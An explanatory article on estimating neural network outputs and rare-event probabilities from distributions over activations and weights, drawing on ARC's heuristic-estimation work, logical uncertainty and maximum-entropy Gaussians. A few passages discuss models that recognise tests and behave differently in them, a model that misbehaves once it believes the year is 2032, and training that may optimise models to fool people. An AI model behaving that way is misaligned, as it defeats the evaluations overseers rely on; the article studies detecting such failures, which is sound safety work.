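# Predicting a neural network's outputs from probability distributions over its activations and weights

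## What is being predicted, and what is uncertain

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers using a much longer list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same output. Anyone who has the weights can find the output for a particular input by running the network, but nobody can run it on every input, so its overall behaviour has to be predicted. One way to do this is to treat the numbers inside the network as random and calculate how likely different outputs are.

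Bayesian statisticians have long put probability distributions over a network's weights, and engineers have worked out how uncertainty in an input carries through the network's layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) traces the engineers' work back at least to formulas that Frey and Hinton published in 1999. Much of the recent work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety and employs Wu, Lecomte and their colleagues. ARC wants to estimate how often a system would do something catastrophic without first having to find an input that causes it.

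### A small network worked by hand

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates matrix multiplications with a non-linear function applied to each unit. Take one with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units first compute weighted sums of the inputs:

z₁ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and z₂ = −4x₁ + 3x₂.

These sums are the pre-activations. The non-linear function here is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its results, a₁ and a₂, are the activations, and the output is y = 2a₁ − a₂. For the input (1, 1), the pre-activations are 7 and −1, the activations are 7 and 0, and the output is 14. For the input (−1, 1), the output is −5.

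Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are now random and independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean (average value) 0 and variance 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the original units. The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to be above their means together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The mean and variance completely determine a Gaussian distribution. If several quantities are jointly Gaussian, their means, variances and covariances completely determine their joint distribution.

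A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so z₁ has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, and z₂ has the same. Their covariance is 3·(−4) + 4·3 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each result has mean 5/√(2π), about 1.99, and variance 25·(1/2 − 1/(2π)), about 8.5. The output therefore has mean 2·1.99 − 1.99 = 1.99 and variance 4·8.5 + 8.5, about 43, which gives a standard deviation of 6.5. Numerical integration gives a probability of about 2 in 100,000 that the output exceeds 40.

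People usually want to predict the average output, the spread of the outputs, and the probability of a given output. All three were calculated from the weights and the input distribution, without running the network.

A language model outputs a list of scores called logits, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and always took the token with the highest logit, which makes the model deterministic. They asked how often a chosen token would have the highest logit when the input is random text of a specified kind, such as a string of random hexadecimal characters. In general, the quantity to estimate is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is the model, x is an input drawn from a distribution D, and C is a test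 that equals 1 when the output has the property of interest.

The hand calculation stops working at the second hidden layer. A pre-activation there is a weighted sum of ReLU outputs, which are not Gaussian, and the units in a layer generally depend on one another. One could still get an exact answer by going through every combination of units switched on and off, because the network is a linear function for any one combination. The small network has four combinations. The MLPs in Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, a public contest to estimate mean outputs, have eight hidden layers of 256 units, 2,048 units in all, and up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations. Contestants receive all the weights, and the quantity they must estimate is well defined, but they don't have enough compute to calculate it exactly.

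### Where the uncertainty comes from

"Uncertain" covers three different situations in this literature, and a single calculation can involve all of them.

The input may vary, because a user could type many things. Saying that the output exceeds 40 with probability 0.00002 then means that it does so on that share of inputs. Even complete knowledge of the network would not remove this variation. Language models usually also add randomness, because they sample each token using probabilities computed from the logits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates studies of rare outcomes over varying inputs from studies of rare outcomes over random generation. But Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, points out that one can still treat the model as deterministic by counting the random bits as part of the input.

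Uncertainty can also come from the forecaster's partial knowledge of the weights or activations. An outside auditor may see only a model's answers. A researcher may have recorded activations on several thousand inputs and have to guess at the rest of their distribution. In Bayesian work, the training data narrow down the plausible weights but don't determine a single set, so the forecast averages over the plausible sets. More data or better access reduces this uncertainty.

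In the third situation, only computing time is missing. The weights and the input distribution determine the mean output, just as the definition of π determines its trillionth digit. The next section discusses what it means to assign a probability to a value that is already determined.

The standard deviation of 6.5 in the small network measures how much outputs vary from input to input. Reading it as uncertainty about the mean would be a mistake, because the calculation gave the mean exactly. In the work of Wu and colleagues, the problem defines the inputs as random and the weights are fully available, so their estimate of the mean is uncertain only because computing it exactly would take too much computation.

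### Averaging over inputs and averaging over weights

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of average for a network whose weights were drawn at random. A quenched average is over inputs, with the weights held fixed, and an annealed average is over weights, with the input held fixed. They stress that most of the theory of wide random networks concerns annealed averages.

In the small network, averaging over inputs can give a very different answer from averaging over weights. With its weights fixed, the average output over Gaussian inputs is 1.99. If we instead fix the input at (1, 1) and draw all six weights independently from a Gaussian with mean 0, the average output is 0, because each output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever activation it multiplies. The same argument gives 0 for every other input. This average is correct for the whole population of such networks,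 but it is useless for estimating the mean output of a particular one.

The terms "quenched" and "annealed" come from the physics of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the couplings between neighbouring atomic magnets, or spins, are random. *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, by Castellani and Cavagna, describes the couplings as quenched when they stay constant while the spins fluctuate. Physicists then average over the spins first, for each fixed set of couplings. In an annealed average, couplings and spins fluctuate together. Probability theory uses the terms in a way closer to what is needed here. For a particle that wanders at random through a random medium, Bogachev (2006), in *Random Walks in Random Environments*, defines the quenched law as the particle's behaviour in one fixed medium, and the annealed law as the average of the quenched laws over all media. A network's weights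 correspond to the medium. A forecast about a particular deployed model has to be quenched, because its weights stay fixed from one user's question to the next.

The annealed average is usually far easier to calculate, though, and sometimes using it does no harm. Castellani and Cavagna call a quantity self-averaging if it is nearly the same in every sufficiently large sample, so the average over samples describes each one. Wide random networks have such quantities. One example comes from an MLP with one hidden layer of n units, n standard Gaussian inputs, and weights drawn with mean 0 and variance 2/n, the scale Wu and colleagues use. When n is large, the average squared activation in the hidden layer is close to 1 in practically every such network.

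For the mean output, however, widening the network does not bring the quenched and annealed answers closer together. Each hidden unit has a mean activation of about 0.56, and the output layer sums n of these with random weights. The variance of that sum across networks is n·(2/n)·0.56², or about 0.64, at any width. The mean output of a typical network is therefore about 0.8 above or below zero, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.2 across inputs.

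For rare events the gap can be much larger. Suppose 999 networks out of 1,000 fail once in a billion inputs and the remaining one fails once in a hundred. The average failure rate over the population is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times too high for nearly all the networks and 1,000 times too low for the dangerous one. The textbook *Statistical Physics* (2013) makes the general point that typical cases dominate a quenched average, whereas untypical ones may dominate an annealed average.

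### Monte Carlo sampling

The default method for all of these questions is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The mean squared error of the estimate, the average squared gap between estimate and truth, is the variance of a single run divided by N. For the small network and 1,000 runs that is 43/1,000, so the estimate of the mean will typically miss 1.99 by about 0.2. Making that error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Wu and colleagues report mean squared error divided by the variance of one run. For sampling this is exactly 1/N, so the error of any other method can be converted into the number of runs that sampling would need to match it.

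Sampling is hard to beat. Its 1/N rate holds for shallow and deep networks, with random or trained weights. Sampling requires only the ability to run the network on inputs from the right distribution, without any understanding of the network.

Sampling estimates the probabilities of rare events poorly. It estimates the probability p of an event as the fraction of N runs in which the event occurs. With 1,000 runs of the small network, there is a 98 per cent chance that no output exceeds 40, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise the estimate is 1 in 1,000 or more, which is at least 48 times too high. The mean squared error of the sampling estimate is p(1 − p)/N, while always answering zero gives a squared error of p². Sampling therefore does worse than always answering zero once p falls below roughly 1/N, which Wu and colleagues also observed in their experiments. And if the event never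 occurs in the sample, one cannot tell whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton note.

Estimating a probability p well by sampling takes far more than 1/p runs, about 100/p for a typical error of 10 per cent. Wu and Hilton could do something like this because their models had at most four layers. They ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about four billion, for each kind of text, to establish the true probabilities of tokens that are the model's top output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. The methods they were testing were limited to 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536. Most people who would want such an estimate for a large commercial model could not run it four billion times for each one.

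Events this rare matter because of the scale on which people use these models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set evaluations of hundreds to thousands of queries against deployed models that process billions a day. If each query independently has probability p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries will probably show nothing, and a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. Larger tests help only so far. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had unreleased OpenAI models answer real conversations from earlier deployments, and they concede that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not turn up in a simulation of 1 million. (The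 chance is about 10 per cent.)

The test inputs may also be of the wrong kind, in which case adding more will not help. In the same work, a detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Hilton gives the extreme case of a model that behaves well until the documents it receives convince it that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that the rest of the news did not fit. Hilton hopes that a method which works from the weights could detect the possibility of such a failure without anyone having to write the convincing article. An audience member objected that a probability estimated under today's inputs may be a poor guide to the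 danger if the danger comes from a change in inputs. Hilton granted that somebody still has to come up with plausible situations. He suggested randomising the details nobody can guess, such as the name of the president, so that at least a small part of the distribution would convince the model, and then estimating the probability of failure over the whole distribution.

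## What a probability about a fixed computation means

SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns a string of bits into 256 bits that look random. Its definition determines whether any 256-bit string makes it return all zeros, but nobody knows the answer. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) estimate that any particular 256-bit string has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and that the probability that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

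The smaller number is a guess at what fraction of strings have a property. The 63 per cent is how strongly someone who can't search all the strings should believe that at least one of them has the property. It isn't a fraction of anything, because there is only one SHA-256. Physicists use a third kind of probability for the positions of gas molecules, which someone could in principle measure but hasn't. A forecast of a network's outputs can use any of these kinds of probability, and what would show the forecast to be wrong depends on which kind it uses.

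### Frequencies over inputs

The 0.00002 probability that the small network's output exceeds 40 is a frequency over inputs, so it only makes sense once someone has specified the distribution of inputs. Whether it is correct doesn't depend on what anyone knows, and anyone with enough computing time can check it by running the network on inputs from that distribution.

An estimated frequency can be a value that the true frequency could not take. Suppose a model's input is a string of ten hexadecimal characters. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings, so the true share of inputs that produce a given output is either zero or at least one in 1.1 trillion. If a method estimates this share as 10⁻¹⁵, the estimate is sensibly read as meaning that probably no input produces the output, with about one chance in a thousand that a single input does. Christiano and colleagues get a similar number when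 they estimate how often a whole number is both a perfect power and a sum of two such powers. They say that their estimate mixes uncertainty about which number is picked with uncertainty about how the powers are spread out.

### Missing information about a state

On the subjectivist view, a probability describes an observer's state of knowledge, so people who know different things can give the same event different probabilities without any of them being mistaken. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this with a coin. Someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and tosses it. A person who knows only this procedure should give heads a probability of 1/2, a person who also knows p should give it p, and a person who has seen the result should give it 0 or 1.

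The physicist Edwin Jaynes applied this view to gases in 1957, in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*. Statistical mechanics predicts properties such as pressure from a probability distribution over the positions and velocities of the molecules. Physicists had often justified the distribution by claiming that, over time, the gas passes through all the states its energy allows. Jaynes justified it by what the physicist knows. A few measurements, such as the average energy, rule out most distributions. From the rest, the physicist should choose the one that assumes the least beyond the measurements, which for Jaynes is the one with the greatest entropy. Two physicists with different measurements of the same gas can therefore be justified in using different distributions. If their predictions fail, they learn that the gas is subject to a constraint they did not know about.

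Critics of Jaynes object that nobody's knowledge causes a gas to spread through a room. Many of them follow Ludwig Boltzmann and explain the spreading as typical behaviour. Of all the detailed arrangements of molecules that fit the description "gas in the left half of the room", the overwhelming majority lead to an even spread. A particular gas will therefore spread out unless it started in one of the rare exceptions. This argument requires a way of measuring how large a set of arrangements is, and a reason to think that the gas's actual starting arrangement is not exceptional.

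A simpler system shows how close the two views are in practice. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. Describing all the balls takes 60 numbers, whose joint distribution soon becomes too messy to write down, so they treat the balls as independent and follow the distribution of only four numbers, one ball's position and velocity. By 20 seconds each ball has almost exactly an even chance of being on the left, so the answer is one half. Jaynes would take this to mean that the starting information no longer helps. On Boltzmann's view it means that about half of all possible starts leave most balls on the left.

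The calculation misses starts in which all the balls move almost straight up and down the table, in separate columns, so that they never collide or cross the middle. Such starts are extremely rare, but they account for most of the remaining bias towards the left after a long time t, because their contribution shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵, while the calculated bias shrinks exponentially.

Much of this applies to a wide network with random weights. The means and covariances of a layer's activations are like the physicist's few measurements, and a forecaster who tracks only those can use the maximum-entropy distribution that matches them, as Jaynes would. Boltzmann's argument also applies, because almost all such networks have nearly the same average squared activation.

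But a forecaster who has the weights lacks only computing time, not information in Jaynes's sense. The forecaster could remove the uncertainty without any new measurement.

The appeal to typical behaviour is also much weaker for a trained network. Physicists have a standard measure on the states of a gas, which the motion of the molecules leaves unchanged. Nobody chose the gas's starting state for its unusual consequences, but training does choose weights that way. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center distinguishes a model from its surroundings because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training, has heavily optimised the model to look good to people and quite possibly to fool them, and nothing has optimised nature in that way. The researcher is therefore willing to learn from samples what users tend to ask, but not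 how the model responds.

Rare outputs are hard to predict even when the weights are random. A result about most inputs gives little information about the few that produce rare outputs, just as the pool-table calculation gives none about the balls that move straight up and down.

### Guessing the result of a computation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty about the output of a known program. The uncertainty is empirical if the program's input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, because thinking can't reveal how the coin landed. It is logical if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which one could work out but hasn't. When the weights and the input distribution are known, uncertainty about a network's mean output is logical.

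A researcher at the Alignment Research Center informally describes a probability about a fixed computation as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. This gambler would give a 50 per cent chance that the trillionth digit of π is even.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that makes these guesses. It takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and always returns a number as its best guess at the quantity's value. The guess may change when someone supplies another argument. A proof checker works on similar material but gives no result until it receives a complete proof.

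The guesses rest on the presumption of independence. To estimate the average of a product XY without knowing how X and Y are related, one multiplies the average of X by the average of Y, and revises the estimate if someone points out a relation. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in essentially this way.

The main example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, so a further presumption of independence gives probability 1 to the unproved conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes.

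The method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and Christiano and colleagues say that they would not be too surprised by none or by several. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs occurred independently and the average was one, we would see four or more about 2 per cent of the time.

Part of the surplus arises because any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance, but all the known corrections together still raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. With these corrections and the exact logarithm, the expected number of pairs in the range is about 1.6, and the probability of four or more is about 7 per cent.

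The estimates for SHA-256 come from applying the same presumption many times. If the inputs to every operation are independent, almost every intermediate value is uniformly random, and each output bit is 0 half the time. If the 256 output bits are also independent, a given string produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ strings, and if their outputs are independent as well, the chance that at least one produces all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), or very nearly 1 − 1/e (63 per cent). No search could check this, but cryptographers have studied the function closely. Christiano and colleagues say that an argument that changed the probability for a given string by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptography.

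### What a good estimator should satisfy

Some rules for guessing are bad because they give inconsistent estimates. Suppose that A and B each equal 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. An estimator that always gives the midpoint of the provable range estimates 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products must equal 1 and the rest 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

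Christiano and colleagues therefore propose several conditions that an estimator should satisfy. It should return the right value for a constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. If an argument contains a proof that a quantity is not negative, the estimate should not be negative either. Irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change the estimate, and the estimator should presume independence until an argument gives a reason not to. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all these conditions, and they doubted that meeting them would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

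Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the estimator assigns 4.5 to each of the 20 digits, for a total of 90. Calculating the first digit, a 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit, a 4, brings it back to 90. After all 20 digits have been calculated, the total is 78. If the digits were uniform and independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 12.8, so a miss of 12 is unremarkable. Before each calculation, the estimator should not be able to tell whether its estimate will rise or fall, because if it could, it should already have changed the estimate.

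In symbols, G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. Iterated estimation requires that, for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Given only the arguments in Π′, one's best guess at one's later estimate should be one's present estimate. A second property, error orthogonality, is that the error Y − G(Y | Π) should be uncorrelated, as judged from any subset of the arguments in Π, with the estimate of any other quantity X that uses only arguments from Π. Otherwise one could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X.

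Both properties are hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about its own output and handling them as a special case, so satisfying it would not show that its other estimates are good. Even the simplest consequence of either property contains the estimator's own code, so it doesn't help anyone still trying to write that code.

Christiano and colleagues then try a more concrete requirement, called accuracy, which is that an estimator's errors be unpredictable on average over a fixed distribution of problems. Let the predictor X be a number that is easy to compute from the problem. An estimator f of Y is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f)·X over the distribution is zero. When X is the constant 1, this means that f is right on average. When X is f itself, it means that multiplying f by a constant would not reduce its mean squared error. Suppose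 Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator f = 3c₂ passes both tests, but it isn't c₁-accurate, because its error is 2c₁, which anyone could predict from c₁.

Accuracy runs into difficulty with a simple problem, the average product of several jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables, the answer is

Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃,

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables, and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables give 654,729,075 terms, and in general nobody knows an efficient way to add them all up. But certain well-organised collections of terms are quick to add, even very large ones, and each partial sum can serve as an argument about the total.

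Merging two arguments can be hard because the best weights in a linear combination depend on how many terms the arguments share. Suppose that, with four variables, one argument adds the first two of three terms and another adds the last two. If the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, as Christiano and colleagues assume, each partial sum should get a weight of 2/3, because both include the middle term. Two equally large collections should each get a weight of 1 if they share no terms and 1/2 if they are identical. Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Their proof covers only linear combinations, but they conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can merge arguments accurately.

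One can estimate the overlap by drawing random terms from one collection and checking whether each is also in the other. Christiano and colleagues show that this gives an approximately accurate merge, but the running time can grow exponentially when the partial sums are nearly redundant.

They also object to accuracy for reasons that don't depend on computing time. The permanent of a matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. Presuming independence in different ways gives three simple estimates of it, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all the entries. The accurate linear merge of these estimates is sometimes negative for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate avoids this and has a natural justification, but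 it isn't accurate.

They think the greatest limitation may be that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. They reject accuracy for these reasons but have no replacement that satisfies them. The arbitrariness matters less for networks with random weights, because the rule that generated the weights supplies a distribution. For a particular trained network, it is much less clear which distribution to treat it as a draw from.

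### Deduction and induction

So far, a heuristic estimator is allowed to run the computation on random inputs and average the results. Christiano and colleagues want to set sampling aside and study estimators that deduce their answers from the definition of the computation. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center calls these estimators mechanistic, but admits to having no clear definition of the word. The working rule is that a mechanistic estimate must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

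His example uses the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. Suppose somebody computes λ for 1,000 of them and the values sum to 40. Sampling treats the other billion values as similar to these and gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that λ is equally often +1 and −1 and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known values give no information about the rest, so the estimate for each remaining value stays at zero and the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

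If the presumption holds, the mechanistic answer is much better. The average of a billion unrelated signs is typically about 0.00003 in size, so the sampling answer's error is more than a thousand times larger than the mechanistic answer's. The 40 would be due to chance, since the sum of 1,000 random signs has a standard deviation of 32. But if λ were positive 52 per cent of the time, 0.04 would be exactly right, and the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until somebody gave a reason for the imbalance. Mathematicians have proved that λ averages out to zero over long ranges, but not that its values are independent. Even the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about the primes, is not known to imply independence, although it would mean that long sums of λ grow only slightly faster than sums of random signs.

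The two methods differ in how they draw inferences from the numbers, not in whether the numbers are random. A mechanistic estimator may choose its 1,000 numbers at random, and Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling with a deterministic formula in place of random numbers still relies on induction.

The rule against generalising from samples also applies inside a network. If two units are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate must not assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a distribution over an earlier layer's activations that was calculated from the weights.

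Estimating a circuit's behaviour by heuristic argument instead of sampling gives up a lot of evidence. Christiano and colleagues concede that seeing a circuit output 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs is much more convincing than a heuristic argument that it usually outputs 1, because no overlooked consideration could undermine the sampling result. They still want the argument for two reasons. First, it can distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², which would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs by sampling. Second, they think it shows why the circuit behaves as it does, whereas sampling would give the same answer even if somebody had scrambled the circuit beyond recognition. A tester needs to know why a model behaves well in tests, because it may behave badly elsewhere.

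### Objections

Ordinary probability theory seems to forbid uncertainty about the output of a fixed computation. One of its axioms, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, is that every logical truth has probability 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that a distribution that respects everything ordinary arithmetic can prove must give probability 1 to the actual output of any program that eventually stops. Under these rules, a forecaster who knew a network's weights would have to be certain of its output on every input before running it.

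The philosopher Ian Hacking raised the problem in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). A person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Hacking suggested that people's probabilities should have to respect a logical relation only once they know of it. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this leaves open what probabilities to assign when people suspect a relation but haven't proved it.

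Logical induction, the answer proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues, changes the standard argument for the laws of probability, which is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than you do can also take your money with certainty, so this standard is too strict for anyone with limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. They require only that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, and they prove that an algorithm can meet this requirement. If nobody has an efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, the algorithm eventually gives each of them about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

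Uncertainty about a fixed computation can be reasonable, and people can hold it to precise standards. But logical induction doesn't supply a usable probability for a given network. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. The algorithm also learns from experience, by favouring strategies that have done well. According to Christiano and colleagues, finding the argument from independence would not raise the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture, although it might eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they have succeeded.

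Garrabrant and colleagues list calibration among the marks of a good reasoner, meaning that about 30 per cent of the statements it gives a probability of 30 per cent should turn out to be true. This test cannot judge a single probability, such as 63 per cent for a one-off fact, but it can judge a method that answers many questions. To test a method on networks, one could draw 1,000 sets of random weights, use the method to state a range for each mean output, and count how often the result of a very long sampling run falls inside the range. One can also ask many questions about a single trained model, as Wu and Hilton did when they estimated the probabilities of many different tokens. Good calibration on random networks would still be weak evidence of good calibration on trained ones.

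Calibration doesn't follow from the definition of a heuristic estimator either. Christiano and colleagues say that its estimates need not be calibrated, because they cover only uncertainty that comes from chance and leave out the possibility that somebody has overlooked a relation. For example, the argument that gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

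The most serious danger for networks is treating dependent quantities as independent. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a circuit with three input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating all the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47, that the circuit outputs 1. The correct probability is 2/8, or 0.25, because the two earlier gates share an input and usually agree. Units in a network also share inputs, so many methods track covariances as well as means.

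They reply that estimates are open to revision, and the equation a³ + b³ = c³ shows how far a revision can go. Presuming independence suggests that it has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, but only about three among numbers up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would have a probability of about 5 per cent if the estimate were right. This is suspicious but not conclusive. However, a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution can be shown to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. Presuming independence also suggests that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has sparse solutions, and this turned out to be right, although Euler had conjectured in 1769 that there were none. The first counterexample to his conjecture was published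 in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Revising an estimate in response to a correct argument can make it less accurate. Suppose A, B and C each equal +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who wants to mislead can choose such arguments on purpose.

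The reply also depends on a reason existing whenever independence fails, and on somebody finding it. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have explained most of the well-studied numerical patterns, at least informally, but they can't prove that such explanations must exist. Finding an explanation can also take a long time. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4, and Christiano and colleagues believe that many decades passed before anyone recognised the heuristic reason. A developer deciding whether to release a model can use only the relations that people have found by then.

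## Choosing a distribution over the activations

There are several ways to choose a distribution over a network's activations. If we know the distribution of the inputs, we can use the weights to derive the distribution at each layer. We can also run the network on a sample of inputs, record the activations and fit a distribution to them. If we know only a few facts about a layer, such as the means and covariances of its activations, we can follow Jaynes and choose the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with those facts.

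Deriving the distribution requires no recorded activations and can give a mechanistic estimate, which fitting can't do because it generalises from a sample. But the exact distribution becomes too complicated within a layer or two. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) therefore replaces the exact distribution after each layer with the closest member of a manageable family of distributions.

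Fitting a distribution to sampled activations captures the effects of training without anyone having to understand them, and it lets the forecast start at any layer. It is unreliable for rare inputs and for inputs unlike those in the sample. Whether or not the distribution is fitted, the forecaster needs to choose a family of distributions, usually the Gaussian.

### Why maximum entropy gives a Gaussian

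The entropy of a probability density p is h(p) = −∫ p log p, which is larger when p is more spread out. Let p be any density with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let g be the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to g is the average of log(p/g) over draws from p. It is never negative, so

0 ≤ ∫ p log(p/g) = −h(p) − ∫ p log g.

Apart from a constant, log g(x) equals −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). This is a quadratic function of the activations, so its average depends only on their means and covariances, which are the same under p and g. We can therefore replace ∫ p log g with ∫ g log g, which is −h(g). This gives h(p) ≤ h(g), with equality only when p and g are the same.

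Suppose the forecaster knows the means and variances but no covariances. The same argument works if g is a product of independent Gaussians, because log g then contains squares of single activations but no products of different ones. Maximum entropy and the presumption of independence therefore give the same distribution here. Learning a covariance lowers the entropy. For two standardised activations (mean 0, variance 1), a correlation of 0.8 lowers it by ½ ln(1/0.36), or 0.51.

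Wu arrives at the same Gaussian by minimizing the KL divergence from p. The Gaussian that minimizes it is the one with p's mean and covariance. So a forecaster who knows only the mean and covariance uses the same Gaussian as one who knows p exactly and wants to approximate it with a Gaussian.

The accuracy of the result depends on the facts used to choose the distribution. In the small network worked by hand earlier, the activation a₁ has mean 1.99 and variance 8.5. A Gaussian with those values gives a 25 per cent chance of a negative activation, which a ReLU never produces, and no chance that a₁ is exactly zero, which happens half the time. The output has mean 1.99 and variance 43, and a Gaussian with those values puts the chance of an output above 40 at about 3 in a billion. The true chance is about 2 in 100,000, roughly 7,000 times higher.

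Gaussians usually fit pre-activations better than activations, because each pre-activation is a weighted sum of many activations. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is nearly Gaussian if its terms are not strongly dependent and no small group of them dominates. Wide networks with random weights usually meet these conditions, but training can break them. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, justify Gaussian pre-activations by both this theorem and maximum entropy, though they call the theorem a loose justification.

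### Families of distribution

The simplest family treats all units as independent Gaussians. It needs two numbers per unit, or 8,192 for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Because it ignores correlations between units, it can give the wrong variance when the next layer adds them up. If 4,096 units each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of only 0.01, their sum has a variance of about 172,000. The independent model gives 4,096, so it understates the standard deviation by a factor of 6.5.

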